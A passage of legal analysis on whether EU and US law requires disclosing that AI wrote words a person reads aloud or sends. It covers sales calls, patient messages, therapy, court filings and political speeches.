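Suppose a minister reads an AI-written speech on housing from a teleprompter. The subject is plainly of public interest, and the words she reads are AI-generated text. But the Commission's definition of published text refers to potential "readers", and her audience only hears the speech, without access to the text.

A speech delivered aloud is probably outside the duty in Article 50(4), although neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the point expressly. The duty applies to published text, which the Article treats separately from images, audio and video. It covers those only when they are deep fakes, a distinction that would largely disappear if spoken words counted as text. Publication is evidently not limited to print, since the Commission borrowed its definition by analogy from EU court cases, several of which concern broadcasting. A televised speech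 may also reach far more people than any article about it, but reaching the public does not make a speech text.

If the minister's office posts the speech on its website, the speech becomes published text on a matter of public interest, and the office must label it unless it is exempt. The speech is exempt if a knowledgeable adviser checked the facts and the site identifies who is responsible. If nobody checked it and the minister first saw it on stage, the posted version should carry a label, even though the audience in the hall had no right to one.

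### Why a real voice is not a deep fake

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things, places or events and would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. The minister's speech might seem to meet the last condition, because the European Commission ties authenticity partly to the content's "source or creation process", and a listener may well assume that she or her staff wrote the speech.

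But her speech does not meet the first half of the definition, because AI generated the words, which are text, and did not generate or manipulate the audio. She speaks in her own voice, and a recording of it is a true record of what she said. The same is true of the worker in case A. Minor technical processing, such as removing background noise from the call, would not change this.

The Commission's examples include a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive who congratulates employees on the year's results. That video needs a label even if the chief executive wrote the whole script. If she reads an AI-written script to the camera herself, the video needs no label, although employees might be more disappointed to learn about the script than about the avatar. The deep-fake rule protects people from mistakes about the animator, the person who seems to be speaking, but not from mistakes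 about the author.

### When the tool reads the caller's emotions

Some agent-assist tools could analyse how a caller sounds as well as what she says, so that the script changes when she becomes irritated. Article 50(3) would then apply. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The pitch and tone of a voice should qualify as biometric data when software processes them for this purpose.

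The firm, as deployer, must then tell the customer that such a system is operating, no later than when she is first exposed to it. According to the European Commission, the notice need not explain why the firm uses the system, though data-protection law may require more. The duty applies whether the system analyses the call live or from a recording.

A customer might therefore hear at the start of a call that software will analyse her voice for signs of emotion, but not that the same software is writing the worker's side of the conversation. Both uses may influence the sale, so their effect on it cannot explain the difference. The Commission's explanation is that emotion recognition can intrude on privacy, while a script by itself does not take anything from the customer.

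The rule probably would not cover a tool that works only from a transcript. If the system infers that the customer is angry because she typed or said "this is ridiculous", it is using her words, not biometric data. The sales tool that Qiu and colleagues described searches a transcript for questions, so its basic design does not require an emotion notice.

The firm would also need to be careful about whose voice the tool analyses, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, with narrow exceptions. A tool that scored the worker's own frustration during the call could be unlawful even with a notice. Emotion recognition systems that the Act allows count as high-risk and will face further requirements. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a 2026 amendment that deferred the dates for high-risk systems, but the amendment did not defer the notice duty in Article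 50(3).

### Personal use

The Act does not impose deployer duties on individuals who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. It therefore does not require a wedding guest to disclose that AI wrote their speech, or a man to disclose that a chatbot writes his dating app messages.

The European Commission reads the exclusion for personal, non-professional use broadly in some respects. Its examples of excluded users include students who have AI write their homework and individuals who post deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. But it treats anyone who regularly earns money from an activity, or does it as part of a trade or occupation, as acting professionally. A person who uses AI on behalf of a professional deployer also falls under that deployer's duties, even as an unpaid volunteer.

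The exclusion does not exempt providers, so the company behind the dating-app user's chatbot must still make sure he knows it is a chatbot and comply with the marking rules. Other laws still apply too, so a man who used AI-written messages to obtain money by fraud could not use the exclusion as a defence.

### Unfair commercial practices

EU consumer law may still apply in cases Article 50 does not address. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers by what they say or leave out. The European Commission confirms that the directive applies alongside Article 50(1).

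The directive is most useful when someone lies. If the customer in case A asks whether the worker is reading from an AI system and he says no, the firm may have committed a misleading practice. The lie would generally also have to be likely to make an average consumer take a decision about the transaction that she would not otherwise have taken. A false claim in the script about a refund or a warranty is a much easier case, and it is misleading whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

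Silence about who wrote the words is harder to challenge. A business must not omit material information, meaning information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. A customer buying home insurance needs to know the price and what the policy covers. She probably does not need to know who wrote the description if it is accurate.

A business may still have to disclose its use of AI when human attention is part of what it sells. The Commission gives virtual coaching and AI companions as examples of services where the use of AI may be an essential characteristic, which the seller must disclose before the consumer signs up. Suppose a company sells "personal weekly letters from your coach", and the coach signs letters that AI wrote from a questionnaire. Article 50(1) probably does not apply because a human delivers the service, but a customer who paid for the coach's own thoughts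 has a strong complaint that the company misled her about the product.

The directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers. It does not protect the client in case B if that client is another company, and it does not apply to a letter to a legislator, since nobody is selling anything.

### Cases A, B and C

In their original form, none of the three cases requires anyone to tell the recipient that AI wrote the words.

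| Case | Direct interaction with AI? | Published text or deep fake? | What could still create a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pitch read aloud | No; the worker relays the output | No; a real voice speaking to one customer | Emotion recognition from the caller's voice; consumer law if the firm misleads her |
| B: email to a client | No; the salesperson sends it | No; private correspondence | An AI agent sending the email itself; consumer law if the client is a consumer |
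| C: letter to a legislator | No; the supporter sends it | Probably not; correspondence with one official | Publication of the letter or its template |

The result is fairly secure for case A because the Commission's customer-service example closely matches that case. It is at least as secure for case B because two separate exclusions support it. The salesperson's email remains private correspondence sent by a person even if she doesn't review the draft properly or read it at all.

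Case C depends more on how the advocacy group organises its campaign. The group is the deployer, and as an organisation it cannot use the personal-use exclusion. Sending 5,000 copies of the same letter to one legislator's office does not make it published text. But if the group posts the template on a public page with a "send" button, anyone can read its facts and opinions about a bill. The group must then label the page or have someone check the template properly and take public responsibility for it. The letters that reach the legislator would still need no label.

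The answer is less clear if a parliament posts the letters it receives online. The parliament is not a deployer, because it did not use the AI system, and the group could argue that it wrote the letter to persuade a legislator, not to inform the public. That argument would be weaker if the group knew that the parliament would publish every submission.

Article 50 also doesn't include a ban like California's new one on using AI to falsely represent that a person took part in a government process. If the group sent letters in the names of people who had never agreed to them, it might break fraud or data protection laws, but the AI labelling requirements would be the same as for genuine letters.

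## What rules govern AI-prompted sales calls?

Case A takes place on the telephone, so US laws on robocalls, wiretapping and deception apply to it. These laws are much older than the bot-disclosure laws, and they generally don't require the worker to tell a customer that AI wrote his lines. But they restrict how the firm can use an agent-assist tool, and one of them has produced a close precedent for a human who delivers ready-made words.

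### Robocalls and artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented beforehand. Such telemarketing calls need written consent. The act doesn't define either type of voice, which left some doubt about AI voices until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that applies the act, ruled on them in February 2024. A month earlier, New Hampshire voters had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to skip the state's primary.

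The FCC's 2024 ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers AI-generated voices, whether or not they copy a real person. The agency reasoned that such messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them".

In case A, a person is speaking. The ruling therefore does not cover him, even if AI wrote every word. In Goffman's terms, the act regulates the animator and ignores the author. (The firm may still need the customer's consent for some other reason, for example because it uses an automatic dialling system to call her mobile phone.)

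A court could read the TCPA differently from the FCC. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts hearing private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act. Still, a judge seems unlikely to decide that a live worker's own voice is artificial.

The FCC's current rules do not require even a fully automated caller using an AI voice to disclose that it is a machine. The caller must have the customer's consent and must identify the business responsible at the start of the message.

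### The FCC's proposed disclosure rule

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to say so at the beginning of each call (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, Federal Register, 2024).

The proposal defines an AI-generated call as one that uses technology "to generate an artificial or prerecorded voice or a text". The technology must use computational methods, such as a large language model, to produce "voice or text content to communicate with a called party" on an outbound call. Read very literally, this definition could include case A, because the tool uses a language model to produce text that the worker uses to communicate with the customer.

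That reading is probably wrong. "Text" here almost certainly means a text message, since the FCC wrote of "voice or text calls" and proposed separate rules for texts sent by an automatic dialling system. The agency also said its definition avoids burdening uses of AI that "consumers never interact with", and the customer in case A never interacts with the agent-assist tool.

Even if the call met the definition, the worker would have nothing to disclose, because the announcement at the start of a call would apply only to callers "using AI-generated voice", and he uses his own. The definition covers only outbound calls, so it would also exclude a call the customer made to the firm.

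The proposal comes closer to requiring authorship disclosure for text messages. A firm asking people to consent to autodialled texts would have to tell them that their consent may cover AI-generated content. Since a text has no voice, this duty depends on what wrote the message. But the customer would get the notice when she consents, perhaps months before the text arrives, and it would not tell her which messages AI wrote. The duty would also not apply to the salesperson in case B if she pasted her AI draft into a text message and sent it by hand.

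The proposal would also exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls. They need an exemption because, under the act, a caller who has software speak is making an artificial-voice call even if she typed the words herself. A worker who speaks words written by software is not making an artificial-voice call. The exemption would not extend to advertising calls, so it would not help a salesperson with a speech disability.

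The AI-call proposal (docket CG 23-362) has no legal force unless the FCC adopts it. Comments closed in October 2024, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule or withdrawn the proposal, so it is best regarded as pending, with no clear prospect of adoption. The FCC remains active on robocalls in other proceedings. In July 2026, its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed changes to a database in which phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls.

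### The soundboard precedent

Telemarketers were using a technology called soundboard long before language models could write a sales pitch. An operator listened to the customer and pressed keys to play recorded phrases in reply. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the operator could also speak directly if the recordings did not answer a question. Customers did not always learn that a live person was there.

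The industry's trade association argued that recordings delivered information and disclaimers accurately and gave work to people whose accent or disability made them hard to understand by phone, according to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Another advantage, that operators could take part in several calls at once, caused most of the problems.

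The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, amended its Telemarketing Sales Rule in 2008 to require written consent for any outbound telemarketing call that "delivers a prerecorded message". It had concluded that an unwanted call is much more intrusive "when there is no human being on the other end of the line".

A telemarketing company called Call Assistant then asked the FTC's staff whether the amendment covered soundboard. The company said its live agents heard every word the customer said, decided what to say in response and could interrupt any recording. In September 2009 Lois Greisman, a senior official in the FTC's marketing practices division, replied that the amendment did not prohibit such calls. She explained that ordinary robocalls lacked "a live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said".

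Over the next few years, consumers complained that the recorded answers did not fit their questions, that no live person came on when they asked for one, and that calls ended when they asked a question. The staff also found that some operators routinely held several conversations at once. At a meeting in February 2016, an industry representative told them that no call centre would use soundboard if each agent could handle only one call at a time, because it would not be worth the cost.

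In November 2016 Greisman withdrew her 2009 letter, effective May 2017, for two main reasons. The letter had treated soundboard as a substitute for the agent's own voice, but nobody can use their own voice to hold separate conversations with several people at once. The calls also did "deliver a prerecorded message", which was enough for the rule to apply, whatever the operator was doing.

The second reason also applies when an operator handles one call at a time. The National Law Review reported that the new position covered some of these calls, such as those where an operator plays a recorded offer and transfers anyone who says "yes". The staff still allowed soundboard for inbound calls and non-telemarketing calls.

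The Soundboard Association sued, arguing among other things that the FTC had made a new rule without the public consultation the law requires. In April 2017 the district court ruled for the FTC, holding that the letter only interpreted the existing rule. A year later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court, voted two to one to vacate that decision and dismiss the case. The majority held that the letter was not a final agency action that the association could challenge, because it expressed the view of staff and did not bind the Commission.

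The appeals court therefore never decided whether a soundboard call is a robocall. It did say that even the 2009 letter may not have allowed handling several calls at once, since Call Assistant had not mentioned the practice when it asked for advice. After the decision, the FTC (2018) told marketers that its staff's position had not changed and that marketers needed each consumer's written consent.

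In 2020, an FCC bureau reached the same result under the agency's own statute when it denied petitions from NorthStar Alarm and Yodel Technologies, two companies involved in soundboard calls. The bureau concluded that having a live agent choose the recordings "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on artificial and prerecorded voices. The FCC's 2024 ruling applied the same reasoning to AI voices.

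### Is a person reading a script like a soundboard?

The soundboard operator and the worker in case A both listen to a customer and deliver words they did not write, and both can break in with their own. If anything, the operator has more control, since she picks which phrase to play, while the tool picks the worker's next line. So if the FTC had kept its 2009 standard, under which the live agent must control what is said, a worker who recites every line would be harder to defend than an operator who uses soundboard as Call Assistant described.

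But the FTC changed its standard, and neither of its reasons applies to case A. The worker plays no recording. He also uses his own voice, so he cannot talk to two customers at once. Soundboard let agents do that.

The business case also differs. Soundboard apparently paid for itself only when agents handled several calls at once, whereas an agent-assist tool like the one Qiu and colleagues tested can save time within a single call. The complaints that turned the FTC's staff against soundboard were mostly about poor replies and the lack of a human. A worker who reads out a relevant answer gives the customer less reason for either complaint, though the worker may sound odd.

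The analogy becomes much closer if the worker stops speaking and instead clicks to approve each AI-written line, which a synthetic voice then says to the customer. It is unclear how US bot laws treat one-click approval in text chat. An outbound phone call is fairly easy to classify, because the FCC has already rejected the argument that the TCPA doesn't cover an artificial voice when a live agent chooses what it says. As the table shows, who wrote the words has little effect on the result.

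| Outbound sales call | Who writes the words? | Whose voice does the customer hear? | Does the voice trigger the consent rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker reads AI lines aloud (case A) | AI | The worker's | No |
| Operator plays recorded phrases | The firm | A recording | Yes |
| Worker clicks to approve AI lines | AI | A synthetic voice | Yes |
| Worker types his own replies, which software speaks | The worker | A synthetic voice | Yes |

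The firm needs the customer's consent in the last row, where a person wrote the words she hears, but not in the first row, where a machine wrote them. This makes sense if the law is meant to limit the number of unwanted calls, since a synthetic voice lets a firm make far more of them than its staff could. It would make little sense as a way to tell people who wrote what they are hearing.

The soundboard episode also shows a practical problem with rules that depend on human control. In the 2009 letter, the staff relied on a company's own account of how its agents worked. They took seven years to find out that much of the industry worked differently and to withdraw the letter. A regulator who exempted AI-prompted calls provided that workers exercised real judgement would face the same difficulty, because a customer cannot hear whether the worker considered a line before reading it.

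### Wiretap suits over agent-assist tools

Most agent-assist tools have to monitor what the customer says before they can suggest a reply, and customers have sued over this monitoring. They rely mainly on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which prohibits outsiders from tapping a call or learning its contents unless everyone on the call consents. Because the firm using the tool is a party to its own calls, the suits depend on whether the software vendor counts as an outsider.

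The leading case, *Ambriz v. Google*, concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers as a "virtual agent" or support human agents. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024), the plaintiff alleged that when a call passes from the virtual agent to a live representative, the software keeps recording and analysing the conversation to help the representative in real time. Law360's *Google AI Accused Of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2023) describes this help as "step-by-step guidance", which makes the product similar to the tool in case A.

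Misael Ambriz, who had called the phone company Verizon, filed the suit in October 2023. He argued that Google was not like a tape recorder that one party to a call uses to record the other. California courts have generally treated a recording device as an extension of the person operating it, so if Google's software is just a sophisticated recorder that Verizon operates, no outsider has listened to the call.

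Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 because the statute exempts telephone companies, but she allowed Ambriz to amend it. Other plaintiffs joined, and MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* lists Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot among the businesses that used the service.

In February 2025 Lin let the amended case go ahead. Judges had disagreed about when a software supplier counts as an outsider. Some treated it as an extension of its client unless it actually used the conversations for its own purposes. Lin followed an earlier California decision, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, which treated a supplier as an outsider if it was merely capable of using them that way. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the wiretap law can therefore cover AI voice products with the "capability" to use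 call data for the supplier's benefit. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warns that this capability may be enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss, regardless of what the supplier actually does with the data.

The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true when deciding the motion to dismiss, and did not find that Google had broken the law. In August 2026, the plaintiffs responded to Google's motion to dismiss a further amended complaint, arguing that Google needed consent for itself and could not rely on the policies of the companies that employed the representatives, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). Google replied on September 10 that the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions" that doomed their claims (MLex's *Google files reply in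 support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled on that motion. Google and Home Depot also face a separate class action, which Guidry's *MAJOR LAWSUIT ALERT!* describes as resting on the same section of California law.

Courts have reached different results in similar cases. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that one court let a claim proceed against the call-analysis company Invoca for allegedly spotting phrases, analysing conversations and detecting sentiment in secret. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. That plaintiff relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which generally permits an interception if one party to the call consents, so the clinics were in a much stronger position than a firm facing a claim under California law.

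Another ruling, *Guerra v. Papa John's*, favoured the defendants in June 2026. Loeb & Loeb argued in *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) that the ruling had "fundamentally shifted the defense landscape" for call centres. This may be too optimistic. The firm was writing for companies that defend such cases, and in October Bleicher and Landis (2026) reported in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that plaintiffs were still suing over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.

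In case A, liability under the wiretap theory depends more on the firm's choice of software than on the script. If the firm buys a tool from a company that can use customers' calls to improve its own products, that company may be an illegal eavesdropper under the capability test. If the firm instead builds an identical tool that runs entirely on its own computers, the theory fails because there is no outside supplier, even though workers read out the same AI-written lines. An in-house tool would be safer still if it could not hear the call and workers typed in the customer's questions.

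A firm can greatly reduce its risk by telling callers at the start that an outside company's software will listen to and analyse the call, and getting their agreement. Like the EU's notice about emotion recognition, this notice doesn't have to mention that the software writes the worker's answers.

Even so, the suits may lead more firms to mention AI on their calls. California lets plaintiffs claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, so a firm that handles thousands of calls a day has a strong incentive to announce the software. A customer who hears this might guess that AI is helping the worker.

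### False claims and silence

General deception law applies to case A no matter who wrote the script. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product.

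If a worker says that an insurance policy covers flood damage and it does not, the claim is false and obviously material. The firm cannot excuse itself by showing that the AI system invented the claim, because the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. The Telemarketing Sales Rule separately prohibits misrepresentations about the goods or services being sold. A firm that lets workers read unverified answers aloud therefore takes a legal risk with every factual claim, whether or not it discloses that it uses AI.

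AI scripts also make false personal claims easier to produce. Suppose the tool displays the line "I have this policy for my own family", and the worker reads it out. The AI system has no family, but when the worker says the line, it becomes a claim about him, and it's false unless he has that policy for his family. Customers may well give weight to a personal recommendation, so the firm could be liable for deception even if everything it said about the policy was accurate.

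Silence about authorship is much harder to challenge. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC treated half-truths as deceptive, but not pure omissions. A half-truth leaves out something needed to make the seller's other statements accurate. In a pure omission, the seller says nothing on a subject and the circumstances give that silence no particular meaning. A worker who accurately describes a policy without mentioning that AI wrote his words has probably made only a pure omission. Customers have long known that call-centre staff work from scripts, so his silence does not clearly imply that he composed the pitch himself.

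The firm would be in more difficulty if it advertised "independent advice from an experienced broker" and had a new employee recite whatever the tool displayed. The customer would have listened, and perhaps paid, because she expected expertise that nobody on the call was using. By not disclosing the tool, the firm would help mislead her about the service, and the advertised claim is likely to be material because it is the reason she called.

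A direct lie is also easier to challenge. If the customer asks whether AI is writing the worker's answers and the worker says no, he has made an express claim, which the FTC presumes is material. The firm could try to rebut the presumption by showing that customers would have bought the policy anyway. There is little direct evidence on that point for case A. The best-known field experiment on sales calls tested what happened when customers learned that the caller was a machine, not that a machine wrote a human caller's words.

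The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule requires callers to promptly identify the seller, make clear that they are calling to sell something, and say what kind of goods or services are on offer. It does not require them to say who wrote the pitch.

### Would a call-centre bill change this?

The most prominent federal proposal is the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in 2025. Its main purpose is to discourage companies from moving call-centre jobs abroad. According to its sponsors, it would also require businesses to tell customers where a call-centre agent is located and whether they are using AI, and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request.

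The safer interpretation is that the bill targets AI that replaces the worker, and that its effect on AI that prompts the worker is uncertain. The right to a transfer suggests this narrower aim because it helps people who are stuck with a machine or an overseas agent, and the customer in case A may already be talking to a worker in Ohio. But a customer might reasonably think that a firm is "using AI" when software writes everything the worker says. If a court read the disclosure duty that broadly, it could cover case A, and also a worker who merely glances at an AI summary of the customer's last call. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

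State law does not appear to fill the gap, since the states' bot and chatbot laws mainly address whether the customer is dealing with a machine. To cover calls in which a live worker relays an AI's suggestions, a legislature would have to say expressly that the firm "uses AI" on those calls, and decide how much help a worker can get before the duty to disclose begins.

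## When must professionals and politicians disclose AI drafting?

Professionals and politicians rarely have to disclose that AI drafted their words, even though patients, clients and voters rely on the speaker's own judgement or sincerity far more than a customer on a sales call does. Most of the rules in these settings instead require a qualified person to check the text. California's law on messages to patients is an important exception, and it may also cover words that a human reads aloud.

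### AI-written messages to patients

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce "written or verbal patient communications" about a patient's health. Each communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat or video. In audio, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters are exempt.

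This is authorship disclosure, because the duty depends on what generated the message. The act doesn't require a machine to deliver it. Suppose a clinic's receptionist phones a patient and reads out an AI-written explanation of her blood test. On a natural reading, the clinic must make sure she hears the disclaimer twice. The worker in case A, by contrast, can read out an AI-written insurance pitch without mentioning AI. The clinic could argue that legislators meant only synthetic voices by "audio communications", but the text contains no such limit.

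The duty does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. In its August summary of the bill, the Medical Board of California (2024) described this exemption as covering written communications, but the final text covers communications of any type. So nobody has to mention AI if a nurse checks the explanation before the receptionist calls, or if she approves an AI draft and sends it under her own name, as the salesperson does in case B.

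The act doesn't define "reviewed". The European Commission interprets the EU's human-review exemption as requiring fact-checking, but a Californian clinic could argue that reading a draft once and clicking "send" is enough. That argument would be harder to make for a nurse who reads each line aloud as it appears on her screen, because it is hard to say when she reviewed it.

Even a deliberate review may miss many errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors AI-drafted replies to patients and planted errors in some of them. Most of the doctors missed each error, and the doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The simulation was small, and doctors may be more careful with their own patients, but the results are a reason to doubt that a reviewed message is always safe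 enough to send without a label.

California added a second law in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities may not use AI to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct unlicensed personnel" in clinical work that legally requires a licence. If the patient asks the receptionist whether to stop taking her medication and he reads out the AI system's answer, the clinic may have broken this law, even if he also reads the disclaimer. The law doesn't apply to communication that involves no professional judgement, such as a reminder.

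The rule is much looser for licensed staff. The facility must take reasonable steps to ensure that they can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs the care they give. A doctor can therefore repeat an AI system's advice word for word, provided she was free to reject it. An earlier version of the bill would also have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, but legislators removed this requirement, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The bill's author had warned that human involvement does not solve every problem, citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

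### Therapists who repeat AI text

Some states restrict AI in therapy so tightly that disclosure is almost irrelevant. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI only for administrative and "supplementary" support, such as scheduling and note-keeping. Neither category covers therapeutic communication, which the act defines to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

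Suppose an AI tool shows a therapist the line "It sounds as though you felt abandoned" during a video session, and she says it to her client. She has probably broken the law, and telling the client about the tool would not change that. The act allows her to use AI only for the permitted types of support, and supplying empathetic lines is not one of them. The act also prohibits AI from directly interacting with clients in therapeutic communication, though she could argue that the AI system interacted only with her.

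Her best counterargument comes from another clause, which prohibits AI from generating therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". This implies that she may use a plan she has reviewed, and presumably explain it to the client, even in the AI system's words. The argument is convincing for a plan she studied the night before, but much less so for a sympathetic remark she saw two seconds before saying it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

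Illinois requires written notice and consent when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and a session is recorded or transcribed. The notice must explain the tool's specific purpose. If that purpose is note-taking, the client learns that AI is being used but has no reason to think it contributes to what the therapist says.

Maine's governor signed a similar law, LD 2082, on April 13, 2026 (Maine Legislature, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick, it allows AI to provide administrative and supplementary support if the professional takes full responsibility for the output. AI may not engage in therapeutic communication with clients, and it may generate recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. *Testimony of Representative Amy D. Kuhn introducing LD 2082* (2026) uses driving directions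 to the therapist's office as an example of a message that AI could draft.

Neither the summary nor the testimony mentions a therapist who repeats AI text to a client. The Maine Legislature's original bill defined both types of support to exclude therapeutic communication, as Illinois does. If the final law does the same, a therapist in Maine who recites AI-written lines takes much the same risk as one in Illinois.

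The first version of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly aimed to stop professionals from delegating therapeutic communication to AI. The version that passed lets them use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law, provided they review and approve "any mental health services". A therapist who considers an AI-written line and decides to say it seems to meet that condition. California's legislature also chose review and approval in a 2026 psychotherapy bill, but the governor vetoed it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026).

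The states disagree about whether a therapist's approval makes AI-written words acceptable. Telling the client that AI wrote them would not be enough under any of these measures.

### Court filings

Courts began to regulate AI drafting after lawyers filed briefs citing cases that chatbots had invented. In the early orders, some judges required disclosure, others a certification, some both and some neither, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade required lawyers to identify the AI tool they had used and the passages it had helped to draft, and to certify that using it had not exposed confidential information.

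Some courts still require disclosure. Lawyers in Miami-Dade County have had to disclose using generative AI to prepare a filing since January 2026, according to county court judge Benjamin's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*. In October, judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, also began requiring a disclaimer. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) links their order to AI-drafted motions in a murder case and to the Georgia Supreme Court's decision to ban an assistant district attorney from appearing before it.

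The newest statewide and appellate rules more often require verification than disclosure. In 2026 Connecticut's judges ordered lawyers, and people representing themselves, to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Anyone who breaks the rule can lose their case. New York's courts issued a guide in October under which lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and keep a record of doing so, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). Practice in New York had been less uniform a year earlier, when Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) described individual judges who required disclosure and others who wanted lawyers to certify an independent review.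 Lawyers would be wise to keep checking each judge's own rules.

This approach makes sense because a lawyer who signs a brief already vouches for it. Under the federal rules, the signature certifies that the legal arguments have a proper basis, even if a junior colleague wrote every word. In Goffman's terms, a court can hold the principal responsible without knowing the author. A judge who reads an invented case wants to know why nobody looked it up, and a "drafted with AI" label doesn't explain that.

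A duty to certify human review can still reveal that AI was used. In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule requiring human review of all filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, describes the version the court proposed in September. Anyone who used AI to prepare a document would have to certify that a person had checked that the sources exist, the quotations are correct and the legal analysis is sound.

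Only people who used AI would have to certify that they had checked its output, so a judge who saw the certificate would know that AI was involved. A court that wanted checking without disclosure could require the same certificate from everyone. Yeary (2026) lists an order by Pennsylvania magistrate judge Phillip Caraballo that has a milder version of the same effect. It requires parties to certify that they have checked "any portion of the document generated by AI".

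Disclosure rules also have to say how much AI involvement counts. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many orders conflate AI with generative AI. Under a loosely worded order, a lawyer might have to disclose that she used a grammar checker or an ordinary legal search engine, and a judge who sees the same disclosure on every brief will learn very little from it. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his own order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dropped a proposed rule in 2024 after lawyers argued that existing rules were enough.

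Lawyers have separate duties to their clients. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), which is influential but not binding, advises that a lawyer should tell a client about her use of AI if the client asks or if the AI system's output will influence a significant decision in the case, but she need not mention every use. For many AI tools, she also needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise cover verification and client communication in separate guidelines.

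The court rules above all concern documents, so a lawyer who reads an AI-written closing argument to a jury would probably have nothing to disclose or certify, although she still must not mislead the court. Judges have reacted strongly when AI replaces the speaker. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeal, played a video in which an AI-generated man began to present his argument. A judge stopped it within seconds and told him she did not appreciate being misled. She would have had no reason to interrupt if he had read the same words aloud.

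### Speeches, campaign ads and canvassers

Politicians have read out AI-written speeches since at least January 2023, when the US congressman Jake Auchincloss delivered a short speech written by ChatGPT in the House of Representatives. He told the Associated Press that he had asked for about 100 words on a bill to create a joint US–Israeli AI centre, and had refined his request several times. In May 2023 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, read parliament a passage and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

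Both politicians wanted people to know they had used AI, because they were making a point about it. Politicians who use it just to save time have no such reason to mention it, so the documented cases are probably poor evidence of normal practice. In September 2025 the British MP Tom Tugendhat accused colleagues of reading out speeches written by ChatGPT, and cited the phrase "I rise to speak" as evidence. A stock phrase doesn't prove who wrote a particular speech, though he may well have been right about some of them.

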